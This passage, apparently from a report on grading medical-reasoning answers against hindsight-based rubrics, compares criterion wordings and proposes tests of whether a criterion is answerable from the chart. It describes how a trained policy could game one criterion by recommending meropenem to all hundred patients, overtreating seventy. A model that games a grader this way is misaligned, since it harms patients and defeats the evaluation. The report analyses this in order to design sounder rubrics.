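The first wording fails a check on dates, but a search for words such as "later" or "day three" would miss it. Whether this wording rewards guessing depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and there may be no penalty.

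The second wording passes a check on dates because it states no fact, but it can still reward a guess in the same way. If the oracle includes this wording only for the thirty patients with positive cultures and writes nothing about the drug for the others, the policy scores highest by recommending meropenem for all hundred, and seventy of them would get a stronger antibiotic than they needed.

The third wording is true of every chart in the group, so it does no harm even if the oracle includes it for only thirty of them. But it gives the same credit to an answer that puts the risk at 5% and one that puts it at 80%, and a doctor might have written it without seeing the lab report. Strict answerability is difficult to apply because hindsight adds nothing if developers keep only what a writer who didn't know the outcome would have written. Yet accepting every criterion that some answer meets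 would count lucky guesses as good reasoning.

Data from the other patients can restore part of what the third wording loses. The hundred lab results show that the risk is about 30%, so a criterion could require an estimate between 20% and 40% for every chart in the group. No single outcome would determine that range, and a model could learn to meet the criterion. The hard part would be finding enough similar charts to calculate the range.

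### Trying each criterion without the future

None of these checks directly measures answerability. The following test is this report's own proposal. Several doctors or language models would receive the question and the chart up to the cutoff, but not the rubric or the later record. A grader who also hadn't seen the later record would mark their answers against each criterion. The doctors or models would then see each criterion and say whether the chart supports it, citing the entries that do.

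The second step is necessary because a low pass rate is ambiguous. A criterion that no one meets unprompted should be dropped if no one can find support for it afterwards. But if most readers can then point to the evidence, it may be exactly the kind of detail that hindsight is meant to reveal. The woman's week in another hospital could be an example. A criterion that nearly everyone meets at the first attempt is fair, but a model can learn little from it.

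Readers who check a criterion against a patient's chart may find support for it merely because its wording suggests what happened. To measure this, the researcher would mix in criteria written for similar patients whose cases turned out differently. If readers accept 70% of the real criteria and 20% of the others, they are probably basing their judgments on the chart. If they accept 65% of the others instead, they are finding support for whatever criteria they are shown.

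Yang and colleagues describe a similar precaution for judging a patient's condition. In their example, reviewers assess patients on the third day after pancreatic surgery, using only information available by 6 a.m. that day. The records include patients with and without later complications, and the reviewers don't know which patients had them.

The first step needs more than a few attempts. If none of ten readers meets a criterion, the true pass rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With thirty readers, the limit falls to about 10%. Language models could make most of these attempts cheaply, but a weak model may fail a criterion that a good doctor would meet, so doctors could review a sample. CLR-voyance's criterion about the 38-hour emergency stay would be a good place to start, because it depends only on whether a reader can find the length of the stay in the prompt.
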